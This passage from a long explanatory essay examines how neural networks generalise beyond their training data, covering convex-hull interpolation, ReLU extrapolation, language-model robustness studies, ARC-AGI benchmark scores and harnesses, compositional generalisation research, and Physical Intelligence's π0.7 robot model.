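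The same pattern appeared in real images. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of pixels considered grew, and it was negligible well before that number reached the whole image. Another test used a pretrained network that describes each image with 512 features. With 10 of these features picked at random, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

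Real images may vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. In a film of a turning car, thousands of pixels change but only the car's angle varies. Balestriero and colleagues showed that new images can still fall outside the hull of the training images if the images trace out a curve that bends through many dimensions. A circle is the simplest case, because each point on it lies outside the hull of all the others.

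"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concludes that today's networks almost always extrapolate, meaning that they are given inputs outside the convex hull of their training data. Since some of these networks also outperform people, an input's position outside the hull can't reliably predict that a model will fail.

How far a test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images may matter more than whether it lies outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lay outside the hull. But even the farthest was only about a quarter of the hull's diameter away, and random points would have been much farther. Yousefzadeh called this moderate extrapolation and distinguished it from tasks outside the scope of the training set, such as asking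 a model trained on pictures of shoes to find tumours in liver scans.

### A smaller space inside the network

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts this geometry but thinks Balestriero and colleagues looked in the wrong space. He trained networks to classify handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their last hidden layer represented each image with 128 numbers. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses those numbers into a few and reconstructs the originals. The classifiers kept their accuracy on reconstructions made from only four to eight numbers. In this compressed space, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images, which was not the case in the hidden layer itself.

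The circle shows how both results can be true. The point at 45° lies between those at 40° and 50° if we describe points by their angle, but it lies off the straight line joining those two if we describe points by their horizontal and vertical position.

But the result also depends on how much the autoencoder compresses the images. With 16 numbers per image instead of eight, only about half of the test images lay inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot found that, in this case, being inside the hull did not reliably predict a correct answer, and that distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor. The networks usually classified an image correctly if it was just outside the hull but close to a training image, and they made more mistakes on images in a sparse part of the interior. The link between distance and errors was stronger in the more accurate networks. Those networks apparently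 did better because they represented new images as closer to the training images, not because they were better at classifying distant ones.

The networks were small, each task had only ten categories, and the test images came from the same source as the training images. Within those limits, the results are good evidence for a weaker version of the critics' claim, that accuracy declines with distance from the training examples. The robot results also fit this weaker claim, since the models' success fell steadily as researchers rotated the camera further.

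### What a usable definition needs

A case's distance from the training data also depends on how the case is represented. Yousefzadeh points out that changing the background of a cat photograph moves it a long way in pixel space, though the right answer is still "cat". In a network's features, a very strange input may be close to familiar ones. He notes that a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no digits, may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat. Measuring distance only in that model's features could make the digit seem like a familiar case.

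Anyone who says that a network interpolates needs to name the space and the measure of distance, and to choose both before looking at the network's errors. Otherwise they can explain every failure as extrapolation and every success as interpolation. The space should separate cases that require different answers. The features of the model under test may not separate them, which is a reason not to rely only on those features.

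For distribution shift, the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation can be more useful when applied to whole distributions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) treats mixtures of the training distributions as interpolation and distributions outside that set of mixtures as extrapolation. Suppose a company has training recordings from one city with 10% rain and another with 30%. A city with 20% rain is an even mixture of the two. A city with 50% rain would need a weight of 2 on the rainier city and −1 on the drier one, so it is an extrapolation even if every scene there looks familiar.

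### How a ReLU network continues a curve

A network produces an output even for inputs far from its training data, and its design largely determines what that output is. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, a unit's output is zero on one side of some value of x and a sloping straight line on the other. Adding up the outputs of many units gives a chain of straight segments with at most one bend per unit, and the line stays straight beyond the last bend.

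Imagine a network that has learned y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. It can imitate the curve closely with many short segments. Near x = 1, the curve has a slope of 2, so the last segment does too. If the network has no further bends, its answer at x = 3 is

1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5

The right answer is 9. At x = 10, the network gives 19 instead of 100. More examples between −1 and 1 would only bring the final slope closer to 2.

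*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly approaches a straight line in any direction away from the training data. These networks can therefore extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear and the training data are varied enough, but not when the relationship is quadratic.

The same error could matter on the road, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h and 55 m from 100 km/h. A ReLU network that learned braking distances perfectly up to 50 km/h, then extrapolated them in a straight line, would predict 41 m at 100 km/h.

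### Building the right structure in

If the designer adds a unit that squares its input, the network can represent x² exactly. Training then only has to set this unit's weight to 1 and all other weights to 0 for the network to output 9 at x = 3. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* reports that networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic functions well.

Finding the shortest route through a road network is a less obvious example. A standard method repeats one step for every junction:

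distance to a junction = the smallest value of (distance to a neighbouring junction + length of the road between them)

Graph neural networks are suited to this because they pass numbers between connected points. If the designer builds in the operation "take the smallest", the network only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can still add correctly on longer roads and larger maps. If the design adds up the incoming numbers instead, the network has to learn to imitate "take the smallest" from the training maps, and this imitation may fail outside their range.

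Built-in structure helps only if it matches the task. Suppose the true curve follows x² up to x = 1 and then levels off at 1. The network with the squaring unit would still output 9 at x = 3, which is further from the correct value of 1 than 5 is. Examples between −1 and 1 fit both curves equally well, so the designer needs some other reason to expect a squared relationship, such as the physics of braking.

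### Familiar tasks with a small change

François Chollet, an AI researcher, applied the "only interpolate" claim to language models in a post that Willison (2024) reproduced, describing them as "a big curve fit" that works through "memorization and interpolation". It is hard to say what a hull or a straight line would mean for a question in English, so researchers have instead taken tasks that language models do well and changed them into less common cases that the same method can solve.

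In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on tasks that included decoding messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed distance along the alphabet. The method is equally simple for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It seems to have relied partly on guessing plausible text. In 2024, the researchers repeated their tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the task or the answer was common.

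*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Accuracy tended to fall when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for an early version of o1. For example, a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

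The errors after numbers were changed are weaker evidence than the errors after irrelevant remarks were added, such as the one about kiwis. The test used 100 templates, and a model that gets about 90% of 100 questions right has a margin of error of about six points. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The errors with irrelevant remarks are too large to be explained by chance or harder arithmetic, but they don't necessarily mean that the models only match patterns. School problems rarely include useless numbers, so using every number is normally a good rule. Children learn it too. When researchers in Grenoble asked pupils in 1980 to work out a ship captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats on board, most of them calculated an answer.

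*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim about chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on artificial puzzles about strings of letters, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models were almost perfect on puzzles like those in training. They failed when the test used new transformations, new combinations of familiar ones, or strings of a different length, and they often wrote fluent steps that led to the wrong answer. A little fine-tuning on the new puzzles fixed the failures, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had merely extended the range of patterns they knew.

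Because the training data was tightly controlled, this experiment is convincing evidence about small models with narrow training. It is much weaker evidence about commercial models, whose training is far broader. Broader training might have helped the small models, just as more pretraining made the robots more reliable in altered scenes.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested large reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to zero on larger ones, even when the prompt included the procedure for solving them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, argued in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* that the result all but destroyed the popular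 idea that such models reason reliably.

This conclusion is less certain because the answers are so long. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs. A model that used the correct procedure and got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the ten-disc puzzle without a mistake in only 36% of attempts. In a short reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the solution for 15 discs would need more text than the models could write, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. When he asked for a program that prints the moves instead, several models wrote correct ones. The study is therefore better evidence of how well models carry out long procedures exactly than of whether they can handle a new rule.

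All these models date from 2025 or earlier. For 2026 models, the most informative tests of performance on novel tasks are puzzles whose designers have kept them secret.

### Puzzles that resist memorising

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how well a system adapts to something new. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the best scores only on puzzles that are not public, to guard against memorised answers. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%, and each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public.

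Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The best score of OpenAI's general models rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. Then o3, a successor to o1, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet said that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models lacked. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles.

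A system can learn to solve many such puzzles through practice, without any general knowledge. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles and the worked examples from the test puzzles. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept in those puzzles also appears in the training set, so the network only had to recombine familiar ones. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

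ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A level's score depends on the number of actions:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

At launch, ARC-AGI-3's human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model that needs 100 actions where this player needed 10 gets 1%. A model that completed every level but used 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, so the score is not the share of games solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

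Scores rose quickly. The table shows results on the standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to present the game to every model in the same way.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

The first figure is ARC Prize's later revision; launch reports gave 0.37% as the best score. The next three figures come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the Opus 5 figure from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

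### Memory and the 99.9% score

On a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes that the model chose to write. The other harness preserves the reasoning and summarises old material when the record gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the scores were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

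Changing the harness had a similar effect on the older model. OpenAI raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by retaining its reasoning and summarising old moves. Neither setting adds information about the games, so part of the earlier failure came from forgetting rather than from the games being new. Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every user and testers report them, but he rejects harnesses built to solve the benchmark.

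In one experiment, with a harness that people had written for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had supplied the understanding of the game, and that understanding did not transfer.

### Adapting to new games or practising on similar ones

Astra's score is not the only evidence that it handles real novelty. The games in the official test were not public, and people with no special preparation had solved all of them. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It can't have done this by trying everything, because that takes many actions.

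ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote compact notes as it played, in a notation it invented for each game. The notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves should follow. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game with guards. It started with route finding, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. A system that only matched a new game to a remembered one would have little use for such checks.

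The opposing argument is that developers can train models on similar games. ARC Prize has published 25 demonstration games, and a company can create thousands more and reward a model for solving them. In a Hacker News discussion under a comment by intenex, a reader quoted Chollet's February 2026 prediction that scores would rise fast if large laboratories targeted the benchmark, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. He expected saturation in about a year, but it took much less time.

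Results across versions of ARC-AGI give some support to this explanation. According to Alberto, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If the earlier scores had reflected a general ability to adapt, we would expect Sol to do better on ARC-AGI-3's simple games. Memory settings explain some of the gap, but with them Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games.

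The two explanations are partly compatible. A model that has practised on thousands of games could learn how to explore, test a guess and plan, and then use these skills in a hidden game with new rules. That would be genuine transfer, but to new games from a familiar family. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's performance comes from such practice without knowing what OpenAI trained it on. A new kind of test, given to Astra before any developer could prepare for it, would be better evidence than another set of hidden games.

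Chollet's view has changed less than the scores have. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He had already credited o3 with adapting to new tasks, so his criticism applies only to pretraining and not to models that work out a solution during the test. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

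Marcus has also acknowledged some progress. In August 2025, he wrote that GPT-5 still had the problems he had described for 25 years, such as breaking the rules of chess. But his first reaction to Astra, which gleem quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* in September 2026, was that it was impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules, and Astra writes them down. He still rejects the claim that AGI has arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, offered "no evidence and no definitions" when he announced its arrival.

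Astra's notes support Marcus's view that symbols help with unfamiliar problems. But the notation for each game came from a trained model rather than from people, which counts against the stronger claim that such models can only blend remembered examples.

ARC Prize itself warns that the games are small, have fixed goals and respond to the same action in the same way every time. The player can also learn by trial and error, since pressing an unknown button loses a few points at most and the player can use the result in the next move. A self-driving car that encounters an e-scooter for the first time can't safely experiment to learn how it behaves.

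## Handling new combinations of familiar parts

Driving recordings made before e-scooters appeared on roads contain standing people, small wheels and things that move at the speed of a bicycle. A model that combined these parts correctly might cope with its first e-scooter without any experiment. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

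Handling new combinations of familiar parts is valuable because there are far more combinations than parts. Suppose driving scenes vary in ten respects, such as weather, light, road layout and the nearest road user, and each has ten possible values. A model has only 100 values to learn, but they form ten billion combinations. A car that recorded a different combination every second would need 317 years to record them all. A log of a million scenes contains at most 0.01% of them.

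Common combinations recur, so the share of future scenes that are new will be far below 99.99%. But most scenes are unusual in some respect. If each of ten factors took its most common value 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 11% of scenes would have the most common value for all ten.

Very large datasets have the same gaps. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, checked which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. Most possible pairs never occurred. Plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing.

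### When the parts determine the whole

Suppose a driving model has learned suitable speeds for three of four conditions:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 50 km/h | 45 km/h |
| Wet road | 40 km/h | not in the training data |

Darkness takes off 5 km/h and rain takes off 10. If the two effects add, the missing speed is

45 + 40 − 50 = 35 km/h

Now suppose that headlights reflect off the wet road and hide the lane markings. This happens only when it is both dark and wet, and it lowers the safe speed by another 10 km/h, to 25. Statisticians call such an effect an interaction. The other three speeds are the same with or without it, so the model cannot detect it from them and drives 10 km/h too fast.

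Interactions also determine how much data a model needs. If the effects of the ten factors add, 91 well-chosen scenes are enough: one baseline scene, plus one for each of the nine other values of each factor. If every pair of factors can interact, the number rises to 3,736. If any combination can be an exception, the model needs all ten billion scenes.

Some interactions disappear when a model represents the quantities differently. The car from the braking example needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road and 55 m from 100 km/h. On a wet road with half the grip, it needs 28 m from 50 km/h. Adding the two effects predicts 55 + 28 − 14 = 69 m from 100 km/h on the wet road, but the car needs 110 m, because halving the grip doubles the distance at any speed. The effects on the logarithm of the distance add, so a model that works with logarithms gets 110 m from the same three observations.

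This kind of change of scale doesn't help when one rule overrides another. A driver may usually pass a stopped vehicle if the way is clear, but not a school bus with flashing red lights. Robotaxis have failed to apply this exception.

### Learning to "jump twice"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built the best-known test of compositional generalisation, SCAN, in 2018. It pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN (Fu and Liu, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*).

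Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were then the standard design for processing language. The networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample of the whole set. In another version of the experiment, "jump" appeared in training only as a command by itself, while other verbs appeared in many combinations. The networks got nearly every longer command with "jump" wrong, although they could carry out "walk twice" and "run twice". They also did badly when trained on short commands and tested on long ones.

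In 2023, Lake and Baroni largely solved the "jump" problem with meta-learning, which means training a model on many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning. Their network practised on many miniature languages in which the same words had different meanings. In each language, it received a few commands with the matching actions and then had to carry out new combinations. Because the meanings changed between languages, the network could succeed only by inferring them from the examples and combining them. It still failed on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than any it had practised.

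Other researchers asked whether ordinary training would be enough with more data or larger models. *-CFQ* (2020) tested models on translating questions into database queries. New combinations remained difficult at every training size, though more data continued to help. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study of model size by Qiu and colleagues, in which larger fine-tuned models did no better on new combinations and sometimes did worse. Larger models did improve when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

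### More combinations or more pictures

"More data" can mean more examples of the same combinations or more combinations. Uselis and colleagues distinguished between the two. Their images varied in two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute had n possible values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. A ResNet-50 network had to predict the value of both attributes.

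If each attribute has three values and each value appears in two training combinations, the network might train on red squares, red circles, green circles, green triangles, blue triangles and blue squares. The test would then use red triangles, green squares and blue circles. Uselis and colleagues report that accuracy was close to 100% on new images of familiar combinations but fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. For example, accuracy in recognising coloured digits fell by around 78%. But in each dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%. The networks had apparently learned that attribute fairly independently of the other, which they had learned less well.

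To test whether more images would help, they trained on only one combination per value and increased the number of images up to fourfold. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. The test is very hard because if every red object is a square and every square is red, the label "red" is as ambiguous as the labels on the star and moon pictures. The result is strong evidence that more images can't replace missing combinations, but weaker evidence about the effect of extra images when the combinations are already varied.

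Adding combinations did help, and so did adding values. Uselis and colleagues also examined the networks' features:

| Share of combinations in training | Features | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Mostly shortcuts | About as good as guessing |
| 25% to 75% | Contain both attributes, but mixed together | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Close to a sum of one part per attribute | Above 90% on most datasets |

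They chose the best version of each network by its score on the unseen combinations, so the accuracies are probably a little too high.

A robot experiment is consistent with these results. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a robot on a third of the commands that could be formed from each of two vocabularies. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, the robot succeeded at 85.1% of the commands it had not been trained on. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, it succeeded at 29%. The smaller vocabulary also provided fewer training commands, 16 instead of 60, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lower success rate came from having fewer words or fewer commands.

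### Why two combinations per value can be enough

The features in the last row of the table have what Uselis and colleagues call a linearly factored structure. The network represents each image as a list of numbers, and that list is the sum of one list for the colour and another for the shape:

features(green square) = green + square

The missing combination then follows from three others, like the speed on a wet night:

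features(green square) = features(green circle) + features(red square) − features(red circle)

Uselis and colleagues proved that, with such features, training a simple classifier on two combinations per value is enough for it to handle all the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, it could learn from 20 combinations and classify the other 80 correctly.

The combinations must also overlap enough that the values don't split into separate groups. Suppose red and green appear only with squares and circles, and blue and yellow only with triangles and stars. Every value appears in two combinations, but a colour classifier could use shape to tell the two groups apart, and it would then call a red triangle blue or yellow. The proof also assumes that the lists for different values are almost all independent, which becomes harder to satisfy as the number of values grows.

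In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, each value appeared in two linked combinations. Real networks failed badly with that amount of variety because they hadn't learned additive features. Two combinations per value are enough to use such features once a network has them, but the networks needed to see most of the combinations to learn them.

Pretraining could supply additive features. Uselis and colleagues tested this with CLIP and with DINOv2, a network that Meta pretrained on images without labels. They estimated a list for each value from only two combinations, then added these lists together to classify unseen combinations. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute. CLIP was best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes, but neither was reliable on every attribute. Classifiers trained on either model's features also kept improving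 as the training combinations became more varied.

### When scaling does lead to composition

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built artificial tasks from a set of modules, each a table of weights. For each task, they scaled a few modules and added them together to form a small network that turned inputs into outputs. An ordinary neural network received an input and a description of the task, and had to produce the same output as the small network. With M modules and up to K in each task, the number of tasks grows roughly as M^K.

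Accuracy on held-back tasks improved as the number of tasks grew, even when the researchers held back 99% or more of the tasks. The number of training tasks that a network needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better, although extra size could have made it easier to memorise the training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues think that networks tend to learn the simpler solution. They proved that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of neurons this solution needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task would take exponentially more neurons.

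The networks handled several kinds of task description, including written instructions and a few worked examples. For each kind, a simple linear formula could recover the chosen modules from a successful network's internal activity.

The two studies disagree much less than their titles suggest. When Redhardt and colleagues scaled the data, they added new combinations, which Uselis and colleagues call diversity. Neither study found that more examples of the same few combinations were enough. Redhardt and colleagues also report that composition fails if a module never appears in training, and that every group of modules must sometimes appear with modules outside it, which is the linking condition again. In both studies, networks that handled new combinations represented the parts in a simple, roughly linear way.

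The two studies differ on how much of the space training has to cover. The image networks needed over three quarters of the combinations for high accuracy, while the networks in the other study sometimes needed less than 1%. The size of the space probably explains part of the difference. One percent of a million tasks is still 10,000, so each module appears in many of them, while three quarters of a ten-by-ten grid is only 75 combinations. The image networks also had to find colour and shape in the pixels, whereas most of the task descriptions identified the modules fairly directly.

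Redhardt and colleagues chose tasks whose modules always combine in the same way, so their result doesn't show that a network would discover an exception, such as the glare on a wet road at night, without an example of it.

### Why long chains break

Many new tasks are sequences of familiar steps, and a sequence can fail even if a system is good at every step. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds with probability

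0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60%

A system would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time to have a 95% chance of getting all 50 steps right. The same arithmetic applied to the long Tower of Hanoi solutions.

The overall success rate depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Up to 99% of attempts could succeed if all the failures happened in the same few attempts, for instance in one badly lit kitchen, but only 50% would if no attempt contained more than one failure. An uncaught mistake can also make later ones more likely. A robot that drops a potato faces a scene that may not appear in any demonstration, because skilled demonstrators rarely drop them.

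Catching errors helps considerably, even when each step rarely fails. Suppose the system notices nine out of ten failed steps and repeats each one once, with the same 99% chance of success. A step then fails permanently only about 0.11% of the time, and the 50-step sequence succeeds about 95% of the time. This works only for mistakes that the system can notice and undo, as when a robot picks up a potato it dropped. A car that turns into oncoming traffic may crash before it can correct the turn.

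### Reinforcement learning on new combinations

Supervised fine-tuning scores a language model word by word, so one wrong action in a long SCAN answer barely affects the average score, even though it makes the whole answer wrong. Fu and Liu tested whether rewarding complete answers would teach models to combine parts better.

The researchers started with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. They gave both some supervised training first, because reinforcement learning alone was unstable. During reinforcement learning, each model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest version, a completely correct answer scored 1 and any other scored 0.

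| Test of new combinations | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" in new commands | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS, meanings of sentences | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, longer geography questions | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
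| CFQ, questions turned into database queries | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped on every test, but usually by only a few points. A more detailed score, which gave partial credit for the right actions and structure, raised Llama to 23.4% on longer SCAN commands, though a short program with SCAN's rules would get them all right. The more detailed score made little difference elsewhere.

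Fu and Liu also let the models answer each question several times and counted a question as solved if any answer was correct. With enough attempts, the supervised and reinforcement learning models did about equally well. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly made correct answers more likely instead of producing ones that the supervised model could not find. When the supervised models were wrong, they often reproduced a combination that was common in training. Both base models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results compare training methods and don't measure what the best models can do.

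### A robot and an air fryer

Physical Intelligence claims that its model π0.7 shows early signs of compositional generalisation in robots. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *π0.7*. It has about 5 billion parameters and is built on a Google model pretrained on images and text. Its training data include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, first-person videos of people, and material from the web. The company also kept poor demonstrations, failures and recordings of its earlier models at work, which developers often discard.

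A model that simply imitated all the recordings would learn an average of good and bad technique. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled them with the step in progress, the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake. A quarter of the training examples also included pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the step. When the robot is running, the operators ask for quality 5, a fast pace and no mistakes, and a second model can generate the target pictures.

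Ai and colleagues trained versions of the model on increasingly large sets of laundry recordings, each with lower average quality than the last. The versions trained with labels kept improving, while those trained without them could get worse.

In another experiment, similar to the test of quantity against diversity in images, the researchers removed either a random 20% of the robot data or the 20% with the most varied tasks. On short tasks for which they had collected no demonstrations, removing the varied data hurt performance much more than removing the random data. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because both versions trained on the same amount of data.

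Physical Intelligence's best-known example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had deliberately collected no demonstrations. According to the company's *π0.7* (2026), the robot did part of the task after a few false starts when told only to load the potato. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The robot could earn one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. It did not have to set a temperature or start the cooking.

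The person coaching the robot chooses the steps and their order, and can respond when one goes wrong. A coached success therefore shows that the robot can carry out familiar kinds of action with an unfamiliar appliance, but not that it can plan the whole task. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that the robot can't simply make toast on request, but tends to succeed if someone talks it through the steps.

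The company then used the coaching sessions to train a planner that issues the instructions itself. On five tasks, the robot with this planner did roughly as well as it had with a human coach. Teaching a task this way takes less human effort because nobody has to steer the robot's arms, but by then the task is no longer new to the system as a whole.

Wording also mattered. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, told the same outlet that an early version of the air-fryer test succeeded 5% of the time, but 95% after half an hour spent improving the instructions. The model evidently already had the skills. But people chose the better wording after watching the robot fail, so 95% isn't a reliable estimate of how often the robot would succeed with an ordinary user's first instruction.

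### New combination or near-match

Physical Intelligence searched its training data for the source of the skill and found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus related recordings in DROID, a public collection of robot data. The company says that these look quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder disagrees in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, because the DROID video shows a robot arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Those steps make up most of the robot's task, which used a potato instead of a bottle.

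Ai and colleagues concede that with such a large dataset, nobody can be sure which tasks are truly new, and that the model may mainly be "remixing" behaviour from other situations. But they argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation.

A new combination of old parts does count by the usual definition. But The Decoder objects that the combination itself may be old, in which case only the robot, the object and the kitchen are new. Transfer across all three would still be useful, though it would be weaker evidence that the model can put together a new sequence of actions. The fine-tuned models that ignored their instructions on LIBERO would probably have failed at such transfer. Retraining the model without the air-fryer recordings would show how much its success depends on them.

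Two other tests are less open to this objection, because copying a close match from training would have produced the wrong action. In one, the robot had to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish bin, the reverse of what its training data showed. In the other, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though the company had collected data only for the opposite direction. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models on both tests, but it needed the generated target pictures for the second.

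### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

The shirt-folding test fits the two-by-two table well. The company had recordings of a small, light robot folding laundry and of a larger robot with two heavy industrial arms (the UR5e) doing other tasks. It had no recordings of the UR5e folding anything.

π0.7 folded T-shirts successfully on the UR5e in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6% when they controlled them remotely. The operators completed more of the task on average, 90.9% compared with 85.6%. Each had three attempts and no practice. That makes 30 attempts, from which 80.6% is not a possible success rate, so one of the published numbers must be slightly off. With so few attempts, the margin of error is also about 14 percentage points. The robot and the operators were therefore roughly comparable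 on a first try, and the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the longer arms better, so it wasn't just replaying the small robot's movements. The best grip depends on the task and the robot together, and the model handled this combination without an example of it. Its training data did include the UR5e grasping other things, which may have been enough.

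Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data and range from 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. If the success rate on each new task were 70%, a robot would complete three in a row only about a third of the time.

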